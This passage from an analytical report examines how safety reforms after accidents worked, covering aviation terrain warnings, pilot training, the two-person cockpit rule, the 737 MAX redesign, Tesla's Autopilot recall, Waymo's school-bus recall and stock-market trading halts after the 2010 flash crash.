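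That calculation is rough. Airbus uses ten-year averages, so its starting figure includes flights from the 1990s, when fewer aircraft had the equipment. Aircraft with terrain warnings also tend to be newer and to have map displays that help crews avoid getting lost. Airbus credits these technologies together, and their separate effects can't be determined from its figures. Airbus also sells new aircraft, so it has an interest in concluding that newer ones are safer.

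Aircraft outside the airlines offer a partial comparison. The journal article *Did Technology Improve Safety?* found that terrain crashes became more common as aviation grew, then declined after ground warnings became compulsory on commercial aircraft. Most of the crashes it studied were in general aviation (private and other non-airline flying), much of which the requirement did not cover. The NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, reports that terrain warnings have cut these crashes among airlines by 98% over two decades. It says business aviation remains at risk, citing 38 accidents to jets and turboprops that killed 114 people between 2017 and 2025. Business pilots also use smaller airports and often have less support on the ground, so equipment doesn't explain the whole difference. But this is the best-supported of the reforms considered here, because the airlines' improvement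 was large and well timed, and it is clear how earlier warnings would prevent crashes. Potter, an FAA official, had already called the system a "stunning success" in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (2006), a report to an industry safety group.

Pilots have to pull up when a terrain warning sounds, so the system depends on human attention just as a hospital's drug alerts do, and doctors override most of those. One difference is that terrain warnings rarely sound without good reason. Before 1992 the FAA had let some operators install a cheaper device that routinely called out heights, whether or not there was danger. FAA studies found the ground warning system superior because it sounded only when necessary, with few unwanted alarms, and gave the pilot instructions. The FAA later exempted crop-spraying aircraft from the new rule after an operator pointed out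 that flying at 50 feet would set off the alarm continuously. An airline pilot may go years without hearing a real terrain warning, and the required response is always to climb.

Some pilots still don't respond to warnings. In May 2026, another NBAA (2026) article reported that current systems give enough warning and are now limited mainly by how crews respond. The association is surveying pilots to find out why the response rate is low. It also advises operators to write a clear policy on what to do when the alarm sounds, so that a tired crew at night does not have to debate whether the warning is real.

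### Training after Air France 447 and Asiana 214

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting. The two co-pilots noticed that they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for handling this. The nose rose, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the crew never recovered. All 228 people on board died. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

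The A330 normally has an engineered control against this accident. Its computers block commands that would stall the aircraft, however hard the pilot pulls. But that protection needs valid speed readings, so it shut off at the same time as the autopilot. The co-pilots then had to take over in a situation they had never practised.

Asiana flight 214 crashed in July 2013 after its crew approached San Francisco too low and too slowly in clear weather. The pilot flying had put the autothrottle into a mode in which it no longer held the speed. Neither he nor the instructor beside him noticed the falling speed in time, and the Boeing 777 hit a sea wall. Three passengers died.

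Four months later, the FAA issued *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), a rule that requires airlines to teach recovery from stalls and other upsets, manual flying and monitoring. The FAA had opened the case file in 2008, before either accident, although the rule seems to respond directly to both. According to AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule*, the rule came mainly from the investigation of a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, in which a Colgan Air captain responded wrongly to a stall warning. Airlines had five years to comply. The FAA also had to set new standards for simulators so that they could reproduce the situations the rule covered, and it did so in 2016, according to its *Air Carrier Training*. Any effect on accidents would therefore have arrived gradually, mostly towards the end of the decade.

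Fatal accidents from loss of control, the category that includes most stalls, fell 72% per flight over 20 years, according to Airbus. But the improvement began well before the training rule, and much of it came from aircraft design. The rate is 91% lower for jets with fly-by-wire controls than for the previous generation. In fly-by-wire jets, the pilot's commands pass through computers that can block dangerous ones. These jets now make 59% of flights, and they had no fatal loss-of-control accident in the decade to 2025. Better training may have contributed to that record. Replacing the type of speed probe that iced up on flight 447 may also have helped, because it made the original trigger less likely.

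The most recent figures can't separate these causes either. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* lists no loss-of-control accidents in 2025. Boeing counts six fatal loss-of-control accidents among large jets in the ten years to 2025, an average of 0.6 a year. At that rate, the Poisson formula gives a probability of e^(−0.6), or about 55%, for a year with none.

It is even harder to tell whether pilots now monitor better. The crews of flight 447 and Asiana 214 both missed information shown on their instruments, and training did not reduce that kind of error in Skitka's experiment. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked an adequate process for assessing how well airline pilots monitored automation. An airline can know that every pilot has completed the monitoring course without knowing whether the course improved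 their monitoring.

Airlines could test whether training helps crews notice a change in automation mode. During the approach in an ordinary simulator session, an instructor would silently switch the autothrottle out of its speed-holding mode and record how long each crew took to notice. The airline would then train half the crews and repeat the test a year later. Crews expect trouble in a simulator, so they would probably do better there than on a real flight, but comparing trained and untrained crews would still be useful.

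### The two-person cockpit after Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The autopilot followed the co-pilot's instructions, so this was not an automation failure. The reform that followed is relevant to human checkpoints because it put another person in the cockpit and European regulators have since changed their minds about it twice.

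The locked door that kept the captain out was itself a reform. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, regulators required a reinforced cockpit door that the people inside control. A crew member outside can enter an emergency code, but a pilot inside can block it to keep hijackers out.

Three days after the crash, Europe's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2015) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or find an equivalent safeguard. It also told airlines to assess any new risks this created. In practice, a cabin crew member would enter the cockpit whenever a pilot went to the lavatory.

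A year later EASA asked the industry whether the measure worked. Individual pilots, who mostly disliked it, sent 86% of the 3,784 responses, so the agency also analysed a more balanced group of 268 from airlines, authorities, trade associations and samples of individuals. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) records that 81 of this group considered the measure effective and appropriate, 165 did not and 22 had no opinion. Critics said it weakened security, distracted the remaining pilot and added to the cabin crew's work. The survey collected opinions, so it couldn't establish whether the measure had prevented or caused any incidents. In July 2016 the agency let each airline decide whether to keep the measure. Its spokesman, quoted by RTÉ, said the assessment depended on how well an airline knew its crew and controlled its risks.

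German airlines dropped the rule in April 2017. DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) reports their argument that opening the door more often would help attackers. They cited 1,074 hijackings since 1931 and only four pilot suicides. That comparison is weak because most of those hijackings happened before airlines had reinforced doors, and because it doesn't show how many more would succeed if a flight attendant stepped into the cockpit a few times per flight. The airlines did not estimate that number. In place of the rule, they promised more mental health checks and psychological support, which may help prevent a deliberate crash but do little about a sudden illness.

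Deliberate crashes are too rare for any airline to have settled the question from its own record. The European agency lists two in the past fifteen years, during which the world's airlines made roughly 400 million jet flights, or about one crash per 200 million flights. By the rule of three, it would take 600 million flights without another such crash to show with 95% confidence that a reform had brought the rate below this level. That is about 17 years of the world's jet traffic at its 2025 level. The published accident rates don't help, because both Airbus and Boeing exclude suicides.

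Better evidence comes from a near miss on 17 February 2024, when the captain of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people on board left the cockpit for the lavatory. The co-pilot had a seizure 36 seconds after the door closed. He switched off one of the flight-control computers and pressed a rudder pedal almost hard enough to disconnect the autopilot. Controllers called three times and got no reply. When the captain came back, he tried the normal entry procedure five times before using the emergency code. The autopilot kept the aircraft on course for the ten minutes or so that nobody was supervising it, and the captain landed safely in Madrid.

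Lufthansa once required two people in the cockpit, but dropped the rule after concluding that it didn't make flights safer. Spain's accident investigators disagreed in CIAIAC's *Incident occurred on 17 February 2024 to aircraft Airbus A321* (2024), pointing out that a second person could have recognised the seizure, raised the alarm and opened the door. They also found three earlier events in Europe in which a pilot suddenly became incapacitated and moved the controls, in two cases disconnecting the autopilot. Both pilots were in the cockpit each time, and the healthy one took over immediately.

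In May 2026 EASA again made having two people in the cockpit its preferred approach. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites the Lufthansa incident and says that airlines with the policy, including those in the United States, China and Japan, have not experienced new risks that outweigh its benefits. The recommendation isn't binding. It exempts flights with fewer than two cabin crew, and an airline can opt out if it convinces its national authority that it has an equally safe alternative.

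So the rule came back mainly to deal with illness, which is a different problem from the one that first prompted it and an easier one for a second person to handle. A flight attendant may not be able to overpower a determined pilot or judge whether the autopilot is in the right mode. Under the 2026 guidance, the attendant only has to operate the door, keep clear of the controls and call for help if the pilot collapses. Most people could do that the first time it was needed, even after many uneventful visits to the cockpit.

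The second pilot has a much broader job, and regulators aren't ready to remove that pilot. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA studied whether large airliners could fly with one pilot and concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate the same level of safety as with two. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to remove the second pilot, but it doesn't measure how many accidents that pilot prevents.

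### New software and another signature for the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with a program called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, the pilots could not overcome it, and 189 people died.

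The first response was to rely on pilots to catch the fault. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for recognising the problem and switching off the motor that moves the tail. Boeing began work on new software, but the MAX kept flying with the old version. FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

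An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed by the same mechanism in March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, killing 157 people. The pilots switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash was an unusually direct test of a post-incident checkpoint. The crew knew of the fault and carried out the key step, but the checkpoint still failed because it required them to diagnose the problem among several alarms and act very quickly.

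Regulators then grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts once per event instead of repeatedly, and it cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling back. These engineered controls work even if the crew does not know what is happening. Pilots also had to complete new simulator training before flying the MAX again.

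The flight record suggests that the MAX redesign reduced the risk of crashes. Boeing lists two MAX aircraft destroyed in accidents by the end of 2025, a rate of 0.27 per million departures, which implies about 7.4 million departures. Both losses came in the first million. If every flight had been equally dangerous, the chance of that would be (1 ÷ 7.4)², or about 2%, so the risk probably fell. Most of that reduction is due to the redesign, which removes the fault that caused both crashes. The extra pilot training would matter mainly if MCAS misfired again.

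Boeing uses standard accident categories that put the Lion Air crash under loss of control and the Ethiopian one under system failure, so someone counting accidents in either category would find only one and miss the repeat. Investigators have to group accidents by mechanism to measure recurrence.

The FAA had also let Boeing employees issue the certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery, but from late 2019 its own inspectors issued every one. They checked whether each aircraft matched its approved design. MCAS was part of that design, so they would have passed both of the aircraft that crashed, and their sign-off can't be credited with preventing another MCAS accident.

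The FAA's inspections of finished 737 MAX aircraft might catch manufacturing defects, but they missed a serious one. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, about ten weeks after delivery, because factory workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA had issued that aircraft's airworthiness certificate, but interior trim covers the panel, so an inspector looking over the finished aircraft would not have seen that the bolts were missing. In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again.

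A 2020 US law made a more relevant change by tightening the FAA's review of new designs. Manufacturers must now disclose more about safety-critical software, and the FAA must look harder at their assumptions about how quickly pilots will respond. A reviewer who challenged those assumptions could have stopped MCAS before it entered service. It is hard to know whether the FAA's reviewers will now stop dangerous designs, because manufacturers submit few new designs and a dangerous one may go unnoticed for years.

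### How aviation learns from accidents

Much of this evidence exists because air accident investigators are independent of the airlines, the manufacturers and usually the regulator. Their job is to prevent the next accident, and under international rules they are not supposed to assign blame. Flight recorders help them work out what the crew did and when. For the Lufthansa flight, the CIAIAC could time the seizure to the second and measure the force on the rudder pedal. It could then tell the European regulator that its policy should be reviewed, and the regulator reversed it 18 months later.

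Aviation also collects reports of events that hurt nobody. The CIAIAC found 287 pilot incapacitations in the European database for 2019–2024, far more than it could have learned about from crashes. But Spain's database does not record what caused an incapacitation, and studies in different countries define incapacitation differently, so their rates aren't comparable.

Simulators let crews practise failures that most of them will never encounter. They also let regulators test a procedure before passengers depend on it, although the results are only as reliable as the test's assumptions. Other fields could build similar simulators, but few have one so realistic that professionals routinely train in it.

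Finally, airlines log every departure, so analysts can calculate accidents per flight rather than rely on raw counts. Outsiders often can't calculate a similar rate for driver-assistance systems in cars, because they don't know how many miles people have driven with the system switched on.

The fatal accident rate depends on which accidents analysts include. For 2025, Airbus counts three fatal accidents and IATA counts eight, half of them involving turboprops, which Airbus excludes. The UN's aviation agency, quoted in Human Progress' *Global Airline Safety Improved as Accident Rates Fell in 2025*, counts four, down from ten in 2024. If the two years had been equally dangerous, the chance of four or fewer of those 14 accidents falling in 2025 would have been about 9%.

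Airbus's and Boeing's figures leave out the deadliest crash of 2025, in which an Air India Boeing 787 came down shortly after take-off in June, killing 260 people. Both manufacturers exclude accidents until investigators have determined what kind they were. AVweb reports that IATA is also concerned that late accident reports are delaying safety improvements.

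## Driver supervision after the Tesla Autopilot recall

Drivers of partly automated cars usually supervise the automation alone and without training, whereas airline pilots do so in pairs after years of training. Drivers may also have only a few seconds to react in traffic. After a series of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, the company kept the driver as the safeguard and changed the software to make drivers pay closer attention.

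Autopilot combines cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of driving automation, so the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the driver as the operator of the vehicle, who must keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road and step in when needed. Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have no junctions, but drivers could also switch it on elsewhere.

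A car cannot sense attention directly, so Tesla monitors signs of it. The steering system measures torque, the twisting force the driver's hands put on the wheel. Torque shows that someone is holding the wheel but not where they are looking. Many Teslas also have a cabin camera pointed at the driver, but it doesn't work if covered. If the software detects too little attention, it displays a warning, then adds sounds and eventually cancels Autopilot if the driver doesn't respond. Even a driver with their eyes on the road can be "a million miles away in your head", according to the engineering professor Missy Cummings, quoted in Krisher (2024), *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*.

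### What investigators found in the crashes

In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating 11 incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot had struck parked emergency vehicles. It widened the inquiry in June 2022 (file EA22002) and eventually reviewed 956 reported crashes. NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), excludes 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated.

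That left 467 crashes. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road. Fourteen people died, all in frontal crashes.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was at least five seconds in 59 crashes and at least ten seconds in 19. A car at 70 mph travels about 155 metres in five seconds. In 135 crashes with records of the driver's actions, 82% of drivers either never braked or braked only in the last second.

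These drivers had met Tesla's attention requirements at the time. So a driver could satisfy the monitoring without supervising the car, much as a second nurse can sign a chart without calculating the dose.

The accidental switch-offs had a different cause. A driver who turned the wheel firmly enough cancelled Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. The crew of Asiana 214 made a similar mistake when they assumed the autothrottle was still holding their speed. Of the 55 such car crashes that NHTSA studied closely, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. Competing systems that it tested let the driver steer briefly and then resumed lane-keeping. Autopilot resisted the driver's hands and then switched Autosteer off, which may have discouraged drivers from helping to steer at all.

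NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on driver attention with a system that did a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on. The agency considered the resulting misuse foreseeable.

Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and said it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. In its view, the driver is responsible for the car, and the defect was that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The crash evidence gives this position some support, because drivers without automation also look at their phones and NHTSA could not establish how often cars on Autopilot crash per mile. Its findings therefore don't show that people crash more with Autopilot than without it. They also leave out the mistakes by Autopilot that drivers noticed and corrected, so they can't be used to calculate how often drivers catch them.

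Tesla's own figures don't settle the matter either. The company receives automatic data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar protection, and its published crash rates usually count only those crashes. NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag. NHTSA's case about the system's design is stronger, because Tesla could expect many drivers to lose attention on long, uneventful journeys.

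### Five changes to the software

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023. It covered 2,031,220 cars and was carried out through a software update that owners could install without visiting a garage. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars had received the update by the end of 2025, so low uptake can't explain any continuing problem. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists five changes.

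| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that Autosteer has switched off | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull of the control stalk; an accidental override then cancels cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention requirements when the car approaches traffic controls, such as lights |
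| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after the driver switches it on |
| Drivers stop supervising | A one-week suspension after three or five forced cancellations, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Drivers overlook warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

Most of these changes improve reminders, which still depend on the driver's response. The suspension locks drivers out, but only after the software has repeatedly detected inattention, so a driver who satisfies the sensors while daydreaming will never face it.

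The single-pull setting comes closest to an engineered control, because it stops the car from holding its speed with nobody steering. However, Tesla left it off by default in cars already on the road, so owners had to find it in a menu. NHTSA's testers also found that a driver could switch it off again, even while driving. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated driving safety, asked in Krisher's report how Tesla could call something a remedy if it "doesn't actually get turned on".

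Tesla could have blocked Autosteer on roads it wasn't designed for, but chose stricter checks there instead. Tesla assured owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* that the recall did not disable the feature. Blocking Autosteer by road type would have taken it away from attentive drivers as well as careless ones, but it would also have prevented crashes at junctions with Autosteer on, whether or not the driver was looking.

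### Crashes after the recall

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the first investigation, NHTSA opened another, RQ24009, to assess whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software and lists no injuries. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override, so the remedy did not eliminate any of these three types of crash.

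It is much harder to say whether these crashes had become rarer. NHTSA had counted 216 in roughly a year up to August 2023, or about 17 a month, and 20 in the four and a half months after the recall, or between four and five a month. But the later count was preliminary and covered only cars with the remedy, which Tesla was still sending out. The apparent fall was also steepest for crashes on slippery roads, which none of the five changes addressed.

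The 20 crashes don't give a crash rate because the mileage is missing. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the remedy.

NHTSA also tested the new software at its own research centre. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began. This suggests that a driver who blocks the camera gets warnings no earlier than before the recall. Cars without a camera may have the same problem, but the test did not include them. The test also doesn't show how much earlier warnings begin when the camera has a clear view of the driver, which is when the remedy has the best chance of working.

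Tesla kept changing the software after the recall. It altered the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation and the period over which the software samples the driver's behaviour. It also released separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA asked why these were not part of the recall. The updates may well have made the cars safer, but they make it harder to tell how much of any fall in crashes came from closer supervision.

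NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) gave Tesla until 28 August 2024 to answer the remaining questions. NHTSA appears to have published no conclusion by early December 2026, almost three years after the recall. Safety experts told Krisher that the agency could seek further changes, limit where Autopilot works or force Tesla to disable it until it is fixed.

Fatal crashes have continued since the recall. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a crash that killed a man while, according to Tesla, driver assistance was on. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more in federal filings. FSD (Full Self-Driving) is a more capable Tesla system that the driver must also supervise, and RQ24009 does not cover it. The federal records are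 redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether these crashes repeat the failure that the recall was supposed to fix.

### Measuring the effect of stricter monitoring

The number of warnings alone is not enough to judge the recall. NHTSA requested weekly counts of reminders to hold the wheel, along with the dates of each driver's suspensions. A drop in warnings after the update could mean that drivers became more attentive, or that they learned how much pressure to put on the wheel to avoid a warning. If warnings rose, the software may simply have become stricter. Hospital override rates are ambiguous for a similar reason.

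A better test would measure whether drivers respond to hazards. On a closed track or in a simulator, researchers could have the car fail to slow for a stationary vehicle and record how soon each driver braked. Half the drivers would use the old monitoring and half the new. They would need a long, uneventful drive first, because people who have just started an experiment are likely to be alert. NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had tested its changes with human participants and whether it had predicted how many crashes they would prevent. Koopman doubted that Tesla had done much analysis to support the changes.

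The gradual release of the update also made it possible to study real crashes. Tesla sent it first to cars with a cabin camera and newer computers, and to the others later, so for a few months both groups were driving in the same weather and traffic. Analysts could compare how each group's crash rate changed when its update arrived, which would remove any constant differences between the groups. Simply comparing the two groups' crash rates would be misleading, since newer cars may have different owners and better sensors. With the mileage NHTSA requested, the comparison of changes would be far better evidence than a count of 20 crashes.

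Suspensions might still change behaviour, because losing Autopilot for a week is a bigger penalty than a warning. The effect depends on how well the software detects inattention. In experiments, holding people accountable for how they reviewed automation had mixed results. Drivers who don't watch the road already risk injury and prosecution, which are worse than a week without Autopilot, but a suspension is much more likely and so might influence them more.

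### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to supervise them, so the company responded to a repeated failure by changing how the cars drive. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

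The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. It asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused to suspend service around schools. The company said that an update on 17 November had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

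Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again too soon. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The update was therefore an engineered control.

The violations continued, and a person's mistake was decisive in one of them. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin in January 2026 and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, though it did not crash.

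This checkpoint turned a correct action into a dangerous one. The car had stopped and could have waited safely until the bus withdrew its stop arms. Another vehicle had passed the bus just before the assistant replied, which may have made the wrong answer seem more plausible. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, so the human drivers there set a low standard for comparison. One safeguard would be to let assistants tell the car to keep waiting but not overrule a stop when the car has detected a stop arm. This would cause some unnecessary delays, and it would fail if the car didn't recognise the stop arm.

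One incident isn't enough to tell how often remote assistants make this mistake. Waymo could measure the error rate with seeded tests, sending its assistants recorded scenes of school buses with and without active signals. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about autonomous-vehicle companies' use of remote assistants.

Another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency found that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the November 2025 update, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus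 citation since March, which is encouraging, though a car can break the law without receiving a citation.

The update may have reduced violations even though most of them came after it. Suppose NHTSA's count began with the school year in August 2025 and ran until early November 2026. That would include about 13 school weeks before the update and 35 after it. Even if the update had halved the weekly number of violations, about 57% of them would still have come afterwards, and more if the fleet had grown. The later incidents do show that the update didn't eliminate the problem. NHTSA is now investigating their causes, which matters because a car that sets off too soon on its own needs a different repair from one that stops, requests help from a person and gets the wrong answer.

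## Automatic trading halts after the 2010 flash crash

Stock exchanges match buyers and sellers too quickly for a person to approve each trade. After US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in 2010, exchanges and regulators responded mainly with automatic trading halts. These are engineered controls, like Waymo's software update, although exchange staff can still cancel some bad trades afterwards.

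During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many buyers had withdrawn, so sell orders matched with whatever bids remained, however low. After the close, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator met and agreed to cancel all of these trades, according to *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a paper by two economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Trades at prices less than 60% away stood, so someone who had sold at 55% below the earlier price could not undo the sale.

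### From circuit breakers to price bands

The first reform was a circuit breaker for individual stocks. Exchanges introduced it for the largest companies in June 2010 and for the rest of the market over the following year. If a stock's price moved by 10% within five minutes, the exchange that listed it paused trading for at least five minutes and then reopened with an auction.

This breaker reacted to completed trades, so it could act only after at least one bad trade had gone through. A single mistaken trade could also halt a stock that had nothing wrong with it. The 10% trigger was the same for large and small companies, and the breaker was off for the first 15 and last 25 minutes of the trading day. Moise adds in *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis* that the breaker halted large stocks too often and that the reopening auctions worked poorly.

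In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing it with a system called limit up-limit down, which blocks bad prices before anyone trades at them. It starts from a reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The reference price changes only when a new average differs from it by at least 1%, and no sooner than 30 seconds after the last change. The system then sets an upper and a lower limit:

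price bands = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

For stocks above $3, the percentage is normally 5% for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. Cheaper stocks have wider bands.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $50, so the price bands are $47.50 and $52.50. A trader who means to sell 1,000 shares mistakenly enters an order for 1,000,000. The order fills the bids from $49.90 down to $47.50 and stops there, because no exchange may trade below the lower band. The unsold shares remain on offer at $47.50, and the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all those shares or the trader cancels the order in that time, trading continues. Otherwise, the listing exchange pauses the stock for five minutes and reopens it with an auction, which can set a price outside the old bands.

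The band is a hard block because no trader can click past it. It also works even if warnings inside the bank that sent the order have failed. In 2010 the same order could have sold shares at $20, and the seller would have lost $30,000 against the reference price on a 1,000-share trade, compared with $2,500 at the band.

A slower fall can continue because the bands move with recent prices. If trades over the next five minutes average $49, the lower band drops to $46.55. The system therefore limits how fast a price can move more than how far, so a stock can still fall on bad news. The pause gives people time to look for that news and cancel outdated orders.

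The design left one decision to people at the listing exchange, who could pause a stock by hand when it was in a "straddle state". In this state, either the best bid or the best offer was outside the bands but the stock had not reached a limit state. Smaller stocks entered it more than two million times in under four months of 2014, and in over 4,000 cases it lasted more than half an hour. Moise and Flaherty found no sign that any exchange had used its power to intervene. Not intervening may have been sensible, because the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), written by the exchanges that run the system, describes a straddle state as simply a wide gap between bid and offer when no orders are trading.

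### Halts and cancelled trades

Moise and Flaherty compared the new bands with the breakers they replaced. Their data covered a period before either reform, a period under the first breakers, two months in 2013 when only large stocks had bands, and nearly four months in 2014 when all stocks did.

| | Before breakers | First breakers | Bands on large stocks only | Bands on all stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
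| Pauses a day, large stocks | none | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Pauses a day, smaller stocks | none | 0.49 | not given | 29.19 |
| Cancelled trades per million, large stocks | 17 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Cancelled trades per million, smaller stocks | 29 | 18 | 11 | 15 |

The first column leaves out the day of the flash crash. "Large stocks" and "smaller stocks" also include some exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of assets and trade like shares.

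Pauses in large stocks fell by about half, as the exchanges had hoped, but pauses in smaller stocks rose about sixtyfold. Part of the increase came from running the system at the start of the day, when the first breakers had been off. Even without the pauses in the first 15 minutes, smaller stocks would have had about 22 a day. Another 36% came in the five minutes after 9:45, when the bands narrowed to their normal width.

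Some of these halts were false alarms. If a stock had not traded at the open, the system used the midpoint between the best bid and offer as its reference price. For a rarely traded stock with a bid of $10 and an offer of $30, the reference price would be $20, even if the shares had closed at $12 the day before. In 2016 the SEC approved a change to use the previous day's closing price instead.

Cancelled trades are a closer measure of harm, and because large stocks got the bands first, they can be compared with smaller stocks. When only large stocks had bands, their rate of cancelled trades was 27% lower than it had been under the first breakers. The rate for smaller stocks, which still had those breakers, also fell, by 39%, so something other than the bands was evidently reducing cancellations across the market. Rates then rose in both groups once all stocks had bands, and Moise and Flaherty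 concluded that the new system had not reduced cancellations overall compared with the first breakers.

This doesn't prove that the bands failed. The data did not distinguish trades at absurd prices from trades cancelled for other reasons. An earlier assessment by the exchanges reached a different conclusion by counting all of a stock's cancellations in one day as a single event. Most importantly, neither count measures how bad the prices were. An exchange might cancel as many trades as before even if the bands had cut the typical pricing error from 60% to 6%.

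Cancellations were lower under both systems than before the flash crash. However, in September 2010 the exchanges had also rewritten their rules on which trades to cancel, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two reforms. A 2016 working paper by Brogaard and Roshak, summarised by Moise and Flaherty, provides better evidence that halts reduce extreme price moves. Brogaard and Roshak studied the US market from 2009 to 2012 and found that the first breakers made such moves less common, though prices also became slower to reflect information.

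### The funds that halted again and again

US shares opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in markets abroad. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts, about 43 times the daily average in mid-2014. More than 1,000 of them were in exchange-traded funds, according to an estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

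The price of an exchange-traded fund (ETF) normally stays close to the value of its holdings because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. On the morning of August 24, 2015, other safeguards against a sudden fall had kept nearly half of the shares that the funds held from opening on the New York Stock Exchange. Traders could not be sure what the funds were worth, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy found that the halts followed both a burst of trading and a withdrawal of the orders that usually absorb it, so the delayed openings were only part of the cause.

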